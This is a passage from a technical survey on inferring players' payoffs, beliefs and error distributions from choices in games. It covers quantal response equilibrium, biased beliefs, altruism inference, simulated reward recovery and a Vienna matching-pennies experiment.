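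Now suppose that the random terms are passing tastes, which the player feels and the assistant can't see. The player always chooses the action with the higher total and gets ln(e + 1) = 1.313 on average. An assistant who always picked the first action would again deliver 1 on average, which is now a loss of 0.313. The player's choices are the same in both cases, so they can't establish whether the assistant helps or harms.

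The two readings differ if the random terms are correlated across players. A player whose private taste is correlated with another player's can use it to predict what the other will do. A mistake can't be used this way, as Hoelzemann and colleagues explain, because a player who could recognise it would no longer make it. But standard QRE assumes that the random terms are independent across players, which rules out this difference.

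Row's habit of choosing Top raises the same problem in a more persistent form. Row plays Top 54% of the time when the money favours neither action. If this is a mistake, an assistant should ignore it and choose the action with the higher expected money payoff. If Row likes playing Top, the assistant should sometimes choose Top even when its expected money payoff is slightly lower. By interpolation in the table of Row's play, Row chooses the two actions equally often when Top is at a disadvantage of about 0.09. If Row does like playing Top, the taste is therefore typically worth about 9% of the gain from 8 to 16.

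Most people would call the habit a mistake if Top were just the option at the top of the screen, but would probably call it a preference if Top meant cooperating with a friend. The observer could ask Row which it was, but would then have to assume that Row's answer was a better guide than Row's choices.

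## Proofs: when players hold wrong beliefs or care about each other's payoffs

Every method so far for recovering Row's payoffs assumes that Row weighs outcomes by Column's true choice frequencies, as QRE requires. Most applications also assume that Row cares only about Row's own payoff. If either assumption is false, the inferred payoffs can be badly wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly.

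### A player who misjudges the opponent

In the worked example, Top is worth 10 more to Row than Bottom if Column plays Left and 8 less if Column plays Right. Row is a logit player with λ = 0.1. Suppose Row always underestimates the chance of Left by 20 percentage points. When Column plays Left with probability q, Row acts on the belief r = q − 0.2 and sees Top's advantage as

$$10r-8(1-r)=18r-8=18(q-0.2)-8=18q-11.6.$$

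An analyst who knows λ and assumes that players' beliefs are correct evaluates this line at q = 1 and q = 0, as before, and infers advantages of +6.4 against Left and −11.6 against Right.

| Column plays Left | Row believes | Row plays Top | Log odds of Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 35.0% | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.10 |

The three log odds lie exactly on a straight line, so the analyst has no reason to doubt the model. But the inferred indifference point for Row is q = 0.644, when the true one is 0.444. If Column plays Left 55% of the time, Top is actually better for Row than Bottom by 1.9, yet a machine acting on the inferred payoffs would choose Bottom.

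*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) gives the general form. Let ψ turn the opponent's actual strategy into the strategy the player perceives. A player with payoff function π(own strategy, opponent's strategy) then behaves like someone with correct beliefs and the payoff function π(own strategy, ψ(opponent's strategy)). Under a different distortion, where Row moved every estimate halfway towards 50%, the analyst would infer advantages of +5.5 and −3.5, so Row would seem to care much less about the game than Row does.

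People acting alone can have wrong beliefs too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe inference in economics and machine learning as depending on people's beliefs about the results of their actions. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it or wrongly think it is closed.

### Using the player's own payoffs to measure beliefs

Watching Row against more opponents would mostly add points to the same wrong line. The exception is an opponent who plays Left less than 20% of the time, because Row can't believe in a negative probability. The analyst instead needs to change Row's own payoffs by an amount whose value to Row is known.

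As before, a bonus worth 5 for playing Top raises Row's log odds by 0.5. Suppose Column plays Left half the time, but Row believes it is only 30% of the time. The experimenter now pays the same bonus only if Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Column doesn't know about either offer, so Column's play doesn't change. Row's log odds rise by 0.15, and the experimenter can recover Row's belief by dividing 0.15 by 0.5 to get 0.3. If Row's belief were correct, the rise would be 0.25.

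The precision λ cancels out of this ratio, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. But the bonus must be worth the same to Row whatever else Row wins, and the offer must not change Row's belief. The analyst must also know the shape of the error distribution to convert frequencies into payoff gaps.

### Using the opponent's payoffs to test beliefs

Economists have more often changed the opponent's payoffs while keeping the player's own fixed. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) used this variation to test whether beliefs are correct in games with many steps. *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) adapted the idea to laboratory games.

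Their earlier working paper, Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, sets out the argument. Let S be the player's log odds, or the equivalent for another known error distribution. In game t,

$$S_t=\alpha+\beta B_t,$$

where B is the player's belief that the opponent will play Left. The payoffs determine α and β, which stay the same across games because the player's own money does. With three games, both drop out of the ratio

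$$\frac{S_3-S_1}{S_2-S_1}=\frac{B_3-B_1}{B_2-B_1}.$$

If beliefs are correct, the right side must equal the same ratio computed from the opponent's actual frequencies. An analyst can therefore test whether beliefs are correct without knowing the payoffs.

The biased Row above would pass this test. The log odds in the table give a ratio of 2, and so do Column's frequencies, because a constant bias disappears when we subtract one belief from another. A Row who moved every estimate halfway to 50% would also pass. The test detects wrong beliefs only when changes in those beliefs are not proportional to changes in Column's frequencies.

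Suppose Row has correct beliefs when Column plays Left 30% or 50% of the time, but still believes 50% when Column plays Left 70% of the time. Row's log odds in the three games are then −0.26, 0.10 and 0.10. The change from the first game to the third equals the change from the first to the second, so the ratio of the two changes is 1 instead of 2. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that Row's beliefs are right in all three games.

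To recover the payoffs, Aguirregabiria and Xie then assume that beliefs are correct in two of the games. The choice of games matters a great deal:

| Games with correct beliefs | Top's advantage against Left | Top's advantage against Right | Belief in the remaining game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | +10 | −8 | 50% (Column plays Left 70%) |
| First and third | +3.7 | −5.3 | 70% (Column plays Left 50%) |

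Both explanations fit Row's choices exactly. Aguirregabiria and Xie suggest using further restrictions to choose the games, such as the assumption that people prefer more money to less. That doesn't help here, because both rows of the table have the same signs. An analyst could also ask players for their beliefs in two games, but asking may change how they play.

The analyst needs less in a symmetric game, where Row gains as much from matching on Left as on Right. An indifferent Row must then believe that Column is equally likely to play either action. If Row underestimates the probability of Left by 20 percentage points, Row will be indifferent when Column plays Left 70% of the time, so the analyst can detect the bias. This works only if Row's errors favour neither action. Otherwise the analyst could mistake a habit of choosing one action for a wrong belief.

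Aguirregabiria and Xie applied their tests to an earlier matching-pennies experiment with 50 students, and their estimates suggest that players predicted their opponents correctly. But with 25 students in each role, each frequency has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so the tests would detect only a large bias. In a second experiment, on coordination, players overestimated the chance of coordinating when it was difficult and underestimated it when it was easy.

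Beliefs may also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) repeatedly asked people what they expected their opponents to do in the same game, without giving them feedback. Most people's answers varied, and Friedman and Ward argue that learning and measurement error can't explain this.

Such variation conflicts with the invariance assumption. If Row's belief changes by 10 points, Top's perceived advantage changes by 1.8. If all of Row's payoffs doubled, the same change in belief would move it by 3.6. Noise in beliefs therefore looks like an error distribution that widens as the stakes grow. Aguirregabiria and Xie allow for this by letting the error distribution depend on the player's own payoffs, but their basic model requires the analyst to know that distribution.

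The analyst can relax this requirement by offering a private side payment for one action, such as extra course credit, that varies randomly across players. The analyst then finds the payment at which players choose each action half the time. If the median error is zero, this payment offsets the other action's advantage, and the analyst can recover the error distribution from responses to larger and smaller payments. In place of the earlier requirement, the method assumes that the side payment's value to players is proportional to its size and adds to their other payoffs.

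### Why payoffs, errors and beliefs cannot all be free

If beliefs can be anything, each new game gives the analyst one new frequency but also one new unknown belief, so even reversed preferences can fit the data. Suppose that, for a different Row, Top is worth 10 less than Bottom against Left and 8 more against Right. When Column plays Left 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, this Row would play exactly as the original Row does with correct beliefs, and with the same positive λ, if they believed the chances of Left were 59%, 39% and 19%. This Row expects Left less often as Column plays it more often, which offsets the reversed preferences.

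Requiring beliefs to move in the right direction would rule out this case but not the constant bias. For any α and β,

$$\alpha+\beta(q-0.2)=(\alpha-0.2\beta)+\beta q.$$

The left side describes a biased player and the right side an unbiased player with different payoffs. The two players behave identically under every error distribution. Changing the player's own payoffs doesn't help tell them apart if the analyst lets α and β change freely with those payoffs, because the equation holds for the new values too. The private bonuses worked only because the analyst knew how much they added to the payoffs.

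Xie (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, leaves the shapes of all three functions open but restricts them in other ways. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to open a shop, and each pays a rent that affects only its own profit. Applied economists rely on such variables too: *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) lists them among the standard requirements for identifying firms' profits. Xie's argument then has three steps:

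1. Assume that at one particular rent of its own, the firm has correct beliefs about its rival, whatever the rival's rent is.
2. Vary the rival's rent. This traces out the error distribution in the same way as changing Column's money did for Hoelzemann and colleagues.
3. Assume that the firm also has correct beliefs at two values of the rival's rent, whatever its own rent is. These two points determine its payoffs at each of its own rents, and its beliefs everywhere else follow from its choices.

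The second step also needs a zero point and a unit. Xie provides them by assuming that the median error is zero and setting the size of the rival's effect on profit to 1 at one rent. The error distribution must not change with the firm's rent, which is another invariance assumption. With more than two firms, the payoffs are still identified, but the beliefs are only partially identified because different combinations of beliefs about several rivals can imply the same expected profit.

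Xie concedes that assuming some correct beliefs "may seem to be a little disappointing" in a method meant to avoid that assumption, but argues that the method needs them at only a few rents out of a continuum, and that firms may have learned what to expect in familiar conditions. This is reasonable, but if the firm underestimates its rival by 20 points at those rents too, the error carries over to its inferred payoffs at every rent.

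Xie also derives a test of correct beliefs that doesn't require a known error distribution. It compares situations in which a firm's rent differs but its probability of opening is the same, since equal probabilities imply equal expected advantages. Hoelzemann and colleagues object that such matches are extremely hard to construct, and report that nobody had applied the test to real data. Because the test compares ratios of differences, it also wouldn't detect a constant bias.

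### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theory limits the possible wrong beliefs by specifying how people form them. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, and in the simplest version picks an action at random. A level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Aguirregabiria and Xie credit the early models, from the 1990s, to Rosemarie Nagel and to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson.

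A level-1 Row in the worked example always believes that Column tosses a fair coin, so Row plays Top 52.5% of the time against every opponent. An analyst who assumed Row's beliefs were correct would infer that Top is worth 1 more than Bottom whatever Column does. Top's true advantage is +10 against one of Column's moves and −8 against the other.

Changing Column's payoffs can't correct this, because a level-1 player ignores them. Aguirregabiria and Xie's method needs the player's choices to respond to such changes, so it would fail here. The private bonuses would still show that Row's belief is 50%.

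A level-2 Row does respond to Column's payoffs. The analyst can calculate how a level-1 Column would respond to a random Row, use that response as Row's belief about Column, and solve for Row's payoffs in the usual way. The theory replaces a free belief in every game with a single whole number, Row's level. But the analyst has to know that level, Column's payoffs and precision, and what level-0 players do. For a mixed group, the analyst would also have to estimate how many people are at each level.

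When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated level-k players, a test that varied both players' monetary payoffs rejected QRE almost every time. An analyst could not conclude from such a rejection that the players held wrong beliefs, though, because players who care about each other's payoffs can also fail the test.

### Players who care about each other

Suppose Row's beliefs are correct, but Row adds w times Column's payoff to their own. Suppose also that playing Top instead of Bottom costs Column 4 if Column plays Left and gives Column 4 more if Column plays Right. Three quite different people then have the same total advantages of +10 and −8:

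| Row's weight on Column's payoff, w | Row's own advantage from Top against Left | Row's own advantage from Top against Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (kind) | +12 | −10 |
| 0 (selfish) | +10 | −8 |
| −0.5 (spiteful) | +8 | −6 |

They play identically in this game, however many mixed strategies Column tries. An assistant that only wants to choose as Row would needs only the total payoff. But the analyst has to separate Row's spite from the rest of that total to predict how Row will treat someone else, or to decide whether an assistant should help satisfy the spite at all.

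Concern for others also undermines the methods that change the opponent's payoffs, because those methods assume that Row's payoffs stay the same. Suppose w is 0.2 and the experimenter raises Column's payoff from Bottom and Left by 10. Bottom becomes worth 2 more to Row against Left, so Top's advantage there falls from 10 to 8. If Column still plays Left half the time, Row becomes indifferent between Top and Bottom. An analyst who attributed the change to beliefs would solve 18r − 8 = 0 and conclude that Row expected Column to play Left 44% of the time instead of 50%. Hoelzemann and colleagues make a related point about Xie's method, which attributes every departure from QRE to wrong beliefs.

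Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate self-interest from concern for others by observing the same agent in different groups. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's total reward in state s as

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, meaning what the agent wants for itself, and $w_i$ is its altruism level. If $w_i$ is negative, the agent gains from others' losses.

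A simplified kitchen shows how a change of partner helps. Ann can pass a plate to her partner, which lets the partner earn a reward later. This is worth 4 to Ben and 10 to Cai. Ann's choices show that passing the plate is worth a total of 1 to her when she works with Ben. She might enjoy passing plates and care nothing for Ben, or she might dislike it and do it for his sake. With Cai, the total is 4. If x is what passing the plate is worth to Ann herself,

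$$x+4w=1,\qquad x+10w=4,$$

so w = 0.5 and x = −1. Ann dislikes the task but gives her partners' rewards half the weight of her own.

In the full problem, the analyst must also infer Ben's and Cai's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem assumes that each agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough to change where the agent's actions lead. Three agents working in pairs can meet this condition. The analyst can then identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, so not knowing the altruism levels adds no ambiguity when the groups are varied enough. With a single group, intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if the analyst knows everyone's altruism, just as a single decision-maker's rewards do.

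The proof covers three ways to hide a change in someone's altruism: adjusting the value of future states, that person's intrinsic rewards, or other people's intrinsic rewards. It rules out each separately and then asserts that no combination would work, which seems to leave a gap.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same known precision. This assumption matters more with altruism because an altruism level compares one person's rewards with another's. If Ben and Cai were twice as precise as Ann, the analyst would overestimate their rewards by a factor of two. The plate would be worth only 2 to Ben and 5 to Cai, and Ann's true altruism level would be 1, twice the analyst's estimate.

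To learn about altruism, the method must also assume that people know each other's intrinsic rewards and play a QRE, which rules out wrong beliefs. If Ann mistakenly thinks that Ben likes cooking, her attempts to help him may look like indifference. The method also assumes that Ann gives everyone else's reward the same weight. Otherwise, the same choices would fit an Ann who enjoys passing plates (x = 1), gives Ben's reward no weight and gives Cai's a weight of 0.3.

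Finally, each agent's intrinsic reward in the model depends only on the state and that agent's own action. In a game with one simultaneous move, Ann therefore can't affect Ben's reward, so her altruism adds the same amount to all her options and doesn't change her choice. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that players can interact through the state. To study matching pennies this way, an analyst would have to add a second step, in which the state produced by the players' moves determines their payoffs.

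## Simulations: recovering the rewards of artificial players

In a simulation, a researcher chooses an artificial player's payoffs and noise model, generates play, and compares the estimated payoffs with the true ones. Nobody can make this comparison for a person's real preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that even if an experimenter asked people to report their own rewards, interpreting the reports would require assumptions about how people err.

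Simulations can show whether an estimator works when its assumptions hold, how much data it needs, and how badly it fails when a particular assumption is false. But artificial players make only the errors the programmer gives them, so simulations provide no evidence about how people err.

### Estimating payoffs and precision together

Virk and colleagues generated random zero-sum games with ten actions per player and payoffs that depended on five features. They drew the true weights at random, rescaled them to a norm of 1, and set the temperature τ to 2 (a precision of 0.5). They then estimated the weights from 10,000 rounds of play drawn from the QRE. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true weights over 50 trials. The last three rows use the estimator from *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, which requires a temperature as an input.

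| Temperature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the norm known | 0.124 |
| Known to be 2 | 0.140 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

The two large errors are almost entirely due to scale. Play determines only the ratio of the weights to the temperature, so assuming τ = 1 halves every weight. Since the true weights have a norm of 1, this alone produces an error of 0.5. Assuming τ = 4 doubles every weight and produces an error of 1.

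Sampling noise accounts for the rest of the error. It contributes 0.14 at the correct temperature and grows with the weights, to about 0.28 at τ = 4. Since the noise is mostly at right angles to the scale error, the total should be about √(1² + 0.28²) = 1.04, close to the error in the table. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single decision-makers, that misjudging an expert's precision only rescales the expert's reward.

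Virk and colleagues gave the method that estimated the temperature the true norm, which is why it did slightly better than the method that was given the temperature. Fixing the norm removes the error in one of the five directions in which the estimate can be wrong. If the noise affects all five equally, the error should fall by a factor of √(4/5), from 0.140 to 0.125. The experiment therefore compares two ways of supplying the scale. If Virk and colleagues had set the norm to 2, the method's error would have been just over 1.

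The simulations also used a generous amount of data. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, as the theory predicts. If the same rate held for small samples, 200 rounds would give an error of nearly 0.9, compared with about 1.4 from guessing the direction of the weights at random. The error bound in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* implies that doubling the number of actions for both players requires about four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

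An observer who takes part in the game may learn faster. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) had a leader choose actions partly to learn from the follower's responses. In simulated games with quadratic costs, this exploration led to equilibrium faster.

Virk and colleagues also withheld one of the five features from the estimator. The errors were larger but still fell as the data grew. This test was easier than it sounds, because they judged the estimate against the best approximation possible with four features. They had also drawn the features independently, so the missing one had little correlation with the others. Real features are often correlated. If routes with more interstate miles have fewer left turns, an observer who leaves out left turns may mistake a dislike of turning for a preference for interstates.

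Using the wrong response curve causes errors that rescaling can't remove, because it distorts the ratios between payoff gaps. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates demonstrators who learn the value of several options by trying them. When the observer used the wrong curve, an error remained even though the observer had the exact choice probabilities.

### False rejections of equilibrium

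A wrong assumption about payoffs can also look like a failure of equilibrium. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated the matching-pennies game from their theorem, drawing each of the two adjustable prizes between 10 and 48. Their artificial players had diminishing returns to money, so a prize halfway between 8 and 48 gave them 66% of the utility gain from 8 to 48. Their errors came from a mixture of two logit types. In the symmetric version, one type was more precise than the other. In the lopsided version, the types also leaned towards opposite actions.

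Each data set contained either 200 choices per role, as many as one participant made in the actual experiment, or 2,000, as many as ten participants made. The players were always in a QRE, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected QRE 5% of the time. The actual rejection rates were:

| Analyst's assumptions | 200 choices, symmetric | 200 choices, lopsided | 2,000 choices, symmetric | 2,000 choices, lopsided |
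|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs, true errors | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Both estimated flexibly | 8.7% | 16.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Payoffs equal money, true errors | 35.7% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| True payoffs, logit errors | 7.5% | 52.4% | 33.2% | 100.0% |

More data made the false rejections more common when the analyst's assumptions were wrong. With 2,000 choices, an analyst who treated money as the players' payoff would almost always wrongly conclude that the players were not in a QRE. The logit assumption did less harm when the true errors were symmetric, because the logit curve is also symmetric.

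With 2,000 choices, flexible estimation largely solved the problem, and the estimated payoff functions and error distributions were on average close to the true ones. With 200 choices and lopsided errors, it still rejected QRE 16% of the time, because the extra parameters fitted chance patterns. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in one person's payoffs. Researchers can get 2,000 choices by pooling data from ten people, but they must then assume that all ten value money the same way.

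A test can also fail to detect that players aren't in equilibrium. With 200 choices, the flexible test rejected QRE for level-1 players only 49% of the time when errors were symmetric and 26% when they were lopsided. An analyst who knew the true payoffs and errors would have rejected it 100% and 82.5% of the time, respectively. Level-1 players ignore the opponent's money, so their choices vary less from game to game and give the test less information. With lopsided errors, the test also rejected QRE 16% of the time for players who really were in a QRE, so a rejection would be weak evidence against equilibrium. With 2,000 choices, the test rejected QRE at least 98% of the time for level-1, level-2 and level-3 players.

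Hoelzemann and colleagues also simulated pairs in which one player reasoned a step further than the other. A level-2 player facing a level-1 opponent has correct beliefs, and a test of that player alone rejected quantal response only 8% to 9% of the time with 200 choices. The same test of the level-1 opponent rejected it almost every time. Both tests used the other player's true choice probabilities, which a real analyst would not know.

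Another simulated player always underestimated the chance of Left by 20 percentage points, like the biased Row in the earlier example. This player passes Xie's test of correct beliefs but violates further conditions in Hoelzemann and colleagues' test. Row receives the prize m only if Column plays Left, so changing m has no effect on Row's choice when Row thinks Left is impossible. A Row with correct beliefs thinks this when Column never plays Left, while the biased Row thinks it when Column plays Left 20% of the time. An analyst can therefore detect the bias by comparing play at several values of m, as long as Row's payoffs depend only on Row's own money.

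### Demonstrators with systematic biases

Outside games, researchers have simulated a wider range of mistakes. Chan and colleagues (2021) started from the standard calculation for a rational planner, who chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They changed one part of this calculation at a time. For example, they inflated the probability of good outcomes to simulate an optimist, and shortened the planning horizon to simulate a myopic demonstrator. Another variation used logit noise.

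The demonstrators acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. An observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward. When the observer treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, the result was often poor, and sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations.

For example, suppose a nearby treat is worth 1 and a distant one is worth 4, and a myopic demonstrator twice walks to the nearby treat. The observer initially gives equal probability to these values and to the reverse, with the nearby treat worth 4 and the distant one 1. If the observer assumes logit errors with λ = 1, each walk multiplies the odds of the reverse by e³, or about 20. After two walks, the observer gives the true values a probability of 0.25%, down from 50% before seeing any walks.

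More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that an observer with the correct model of a bias can learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. In the random environments, every bias they tried except one based on loss aversion had this effect at some strength. They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre, and the observer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed led the driver to overtake by going off the road, and the observer eliminated half of the initial uncertainty about the reward.

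This is the same advantage that logit errors have over perfect maximising, and it also depends on the observer knowing how the demonstrator errs. That knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, since in many cases an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed logit noise. Confusing two kinds of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model of the demonstrator has to be. They proved that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can differ very slightly from the model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If the log probability of each action is a strongly concave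 function of the reward weights θ, small differences are much less harmful:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here c measures the curvature, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model's prediction. The bound is weak when behaviour barely responds to the reward, because c is then small. In simulated gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

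This is encouraging for people who build better models of human behaviour, but the observer can't use the bound to check an estimate, because D compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the model's predictions at the true weights, which are unknown. A good fit doesn't show that D is small either, since a model that assumed correct beliefs fitted the biased Row perfectly at the wrong payoffs.

### Fitting the precision

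An observer who doesn't know which bias a person has could keep the logit model and adjust only its precision. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated demonstrators in gridworlds in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave each demonstrator four known rewards and estimated the precision from its behaviour, then used this precision to infer an unknown reward from five demonstrations. They measured success by regret, which is how much of the true reward someone would lose by acting on the estimate.

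When the demonstrators were logit, the fitted precision worked nearly as well as the true one, and much better than a default of λ = 1 if the demonstrators were very noisy. Fitting the precision also reduced regret for myopic demonstrators and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, though an observer who knew the exact bias often still did much better. It didn't help for optimists.

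Part of the explanation is that the best-fitting precision for a strong optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value estimated on known rewards was wrong for the unknown one. This variation violates the invariance assumption. Under severe myopia, the precision was stable and the logit model fitted the behaviour well, but the reward still could not be recovered because almost every candidate fitted about equally well.

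Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating the precision was worse than underestimating it. An observer who assumes a high precision treats each mistake as strong evidence about preferences. In the treats example, assuming λ = 0.1 instead of 1 would reduce the observer's belief in the truth only from 50% to 35% after two walks. But the belief would keep falling with further walks, so assuming a low precision only slows this decline. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested every combination of four true and four assumed precisions, with 30 repetitions, and also found that it was better to underestimate slightly.

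These results seem to conflict with those of Virk and colleagues, whose largest error came from assuming too low a precision (τ = 4). But Virk and colleagues measured error in the weights, whereas Ghosal and colleagues measured regret. Doubling all the weights puts them further from the truth than halving them does, but neither changes which action is best, so neither causes any regret. Virk and colleagues' estimator could also compensate for a wrong precision by rescaling the weights. Ghosal and colleagues' observers had only five demonstrations and chose from a fixed list of 1,000 rewards, which may not have included a rescaled version of the true one. I suspect this explains most of the difference.

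The calibration step would be hard to repeat with people, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, because an experimenter can only ask or pay a person to pursue a known reward, whereas a programmer can build one into an artificial demonstrator. If the person also cares about something else during calibration, the observer will count some of their preferences as noise.

### Precision that varies

A single precision implies that a person is equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, instead give each feature its own precision. In their model, the probability of a course of action with features φ is

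$$P \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

This makes the scale ambiguity much more harmful, because behaviour now determines only the product λᵢθᵢ for each feature and the observer can no longer recover the relative weights. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry coffee past a laptop. If they care twice as much about the laptop as about keeping the cup upright, but are half as careful about the laptop, they will behave just like someone who cares about both equally and is equally careful with both. If the arm's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it.

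Merker and colleagues' method identifies features that vary more than they should if the demonstrator were attending to them. The robot then names these features and requests more demonstrations. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, the robot behaved better than when it requested demonstrations about randomly chosen features, and nearly as well as an observer who knew which features the demonstrator had neglected.

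The simulated demonstrators always paid attention to a feature once the robot named it. In the main tests they also cared about all four features, so they neglected a feature only when they weren't paying attention to it. The results therefore show that the extra demonstrations help if people respond to the request as intended. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same model to questions about which of two courses of action a person prefers. The robot decides in advance which features it will assume the person considers in each answer.

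Precision can also vary between judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's comparisons of AI outputs. The adjustment makes comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias count for less. This requires recognising the bias, which can't be done from the comparisons alone.

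A player may also still be learning what the outcomes are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a demonstrator who makes logit choices based on an estimate of the reward, and this estimate gradually approaches the truth. Early choices reveal what the demonstrator believed at the time, so more demonstrations from that period would only help the observer estimate those mistaken values more precisely.

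## Laboratory tests of whether human errors fit the quantal response model

An experimenter can study how people err by setting the money payoffs, watching people play, and comparing their choices with the ones that would have earned the most. The comparison assumes that players care only about their own money. But by varying the payoffs, the experimenter can check whether one payoff function and one error distribution account for play in every game. If they don't, payoffs inferred from the same model in other settings are suspect.

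### The Vienna experiment

In December 2022, Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 100 students at the University of Vienna to play the matching-pennies game from their identification theorem. Half played as Row and half as Column, and each student played 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents. Row's prize for Top-Left and Column's prize for Bottom-Left changed from round to round, each taking one of 20 values between 10 and 48. Each student received the earnings from one randomly chosen round plus €5 for attending, for an average total of €19.18.

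Nash equilibrium predicts that Row's own prize has no effect on Row's play, but the students did respond to their own prizes. With Column's prize at 28, a regression on the students' choices implies that Row plays Top 51% of the time when Row's prize is 10 and 74% when it is 48. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts an effect in this direction.

To test whether QRE also gets the details right, Hoelzemann and colleagues fitted it to all the choices together, then added a term that let play depart from QRE whenever both prizes were between 16 and 42, as they were in about half the rounds. If the students were in a QRE with stable payoffs and errors, this term should make almost no difference. The test statistic would average about 6 and exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time.

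| Payoffs | Errors | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to money | Logit | 245.7 |
| Estimated | Logit | 181.5 |
| Equal to money | Estimated | 94.7 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 93.8 |

The test rejects QRE in every row. But with 10,000 choices in each role, it can detect departures too small to matter for most purposes, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also measured how well each version fits. On their scale, 0% is the fit of a coin toss and 100% is the fit of a flexible statistical summary of the actual frequencies. Both versions with estimated errors score above 90%, and both logit versions score lower. The ranking is the same when each version is fitted to half the students and used to predict the other half.

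Letting payoffs differ from money lowers the statistic in the table by 64 if errors are assumed to be logit, but by only 1 if the error distribution is estimated too. An observer who assumed logit errors would therefore find strong evidence that the students didn't value money in proportion to its amount, but most of that evidence would come from using the wrong error curve. With flexible errors, the estimated payoff function is close to a straight line up to about €40 and shows some sign of diminishing returns only above that.

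The estimated errors differ from logit errors in that small and very large errors are more common, and moderate errors rarer, than in a logistic distribution of the same variance.

The errors are also biased, by an average of about €3, or 6% of the largest prize. Hoelzemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to choose the action at the top of the screen by mistake. But the adjustable prize always belonged to the same action, so the bias could also reflect how people felt about that prize. Even the direction of the bias is unclear. With both prizes at 28, the regression implies that Row plays Top 63% of the time. Left is then worth about 2.4 more to Column than Right, yet Column plays Left only 46% of the time. If Left was the upper row on Column's screen, Column players were biased against the top action.

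Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested each student separately, using the actual choice frequencies in the other role as the student's beliefs. With money as the payoff and logit errors, they rejected quantal response for 70% of the students. Estimating either the payoffs or the errors reduced this to about 50%, and estimating both reduced it to 30%. Judging by how the test performed in their simulations, some but not all of the rejections in that 30% are probably false alarms, and the students who passed were probably paying some attention to their opponents' incentives.

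### Risk aversion in matching pennies

Logit QRE with money payoffs tends to overestimate how strongly players respond to a large prize, as it did for Row in the first 16 rounds of Ochs's experiment. One explanation is that a prize four times as large is worth less than four times as much to the player.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey pursued this idea in a 2003 study of several matching-pennies games. They kept the logit errors but estimated the curvature of the payoff function. According to Hoelzemann and colleagues, who used the results to design their simulations, a prize's value was proportional to its size raised to the power 0.6, so a prize half the size of the top one was worth 66% as much instead of 50%.

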